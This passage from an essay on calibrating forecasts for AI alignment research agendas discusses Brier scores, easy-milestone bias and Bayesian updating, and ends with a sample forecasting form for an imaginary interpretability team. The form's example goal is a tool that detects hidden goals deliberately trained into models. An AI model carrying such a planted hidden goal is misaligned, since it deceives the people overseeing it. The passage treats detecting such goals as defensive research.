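A leader who wants a good score can choose easy milestones. If a team gives each of 20 routine events, such as submitting a paper, a 95% chance and 19 of them happen, its Brier score is about 0.05, which is excellent but doesn't measure whether the agenda will work. Forecasters may do this without meaning to. Prieto notes that long-range forecasts have scored better than short-range ones on PredictionBook, a website where people choose their own questions, perhaps because people pick long-range questions only when they look easy. The simplest remedy is to let a critic choose some of the milestones.

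Even demanding milestones may reveal little about the final outcome. Suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of fully solving alignment. If it is going to succeed, it has a 90% chance of meeting its early milestones, and if it is going to fail, it still has a 60% chance. Meeting them raises the chance of a full solution to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 7\%.$$

Missing the milestones lowers an agenda's chance of success to about 1%. In this example, milestones are much better at identifying agendas to drop than at showing that one will succeed.

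Researchers' estimates for their own agendas can therefore become more accurate for technical goals with dates, but nobody can directly calibrate an estimate of full success. A leader can still keep that estimate consistent with the estimate for the whole field, show how it depends on the milestones, and revise it in public.

### A form for an agenda

A team could put all of this on one page and update it every year. The outsiders should write down their odds before seeing the team's, and someone outside the team should judge whether the milestones were met. The example below is for an imaginary interpretability team.

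| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Success event** | By the end of 2029, our tool finds the hidden goal in 9 of 10 models that an outside group has trained to have one, and at least one leading developer requires the test before release. |
| **Conditions** | Funding for eight researchers until then, and access to the internals of leading models. |
| **Our odds** | 30% if the conditions hold. We give them a 50% chance and could not succeed without them, so 15% overall. |
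| **Odds for the whole problem** | 20% that anyone solves alignment in time, and 1% that our agenda is the main reason. |
| **Similar projects** | 3 of 12 comparable technical goals met on time. |
| **Outsiders' odds** | 8% overall, the average of five people, including two from rival agendas. |
| **Milestone for June 2027** | The tool finds the hidden goal in 6 of 10 test models. Our odds: 60%. Outsiders: 35%. |
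| **Milestone for December 2027, chosen by a critic** | The tool beats the best simple detector on a kind of model it has not seen before. Our odds: 50%. Outsiders: 20%. |
| **What would make us stop** | A simple detector does as well as our tool in two tests in a row, or we miss both milestones and cannot explain why within six months. |
| **Next review** | January 2028, with every forecast above copied out unchanged and scored. |
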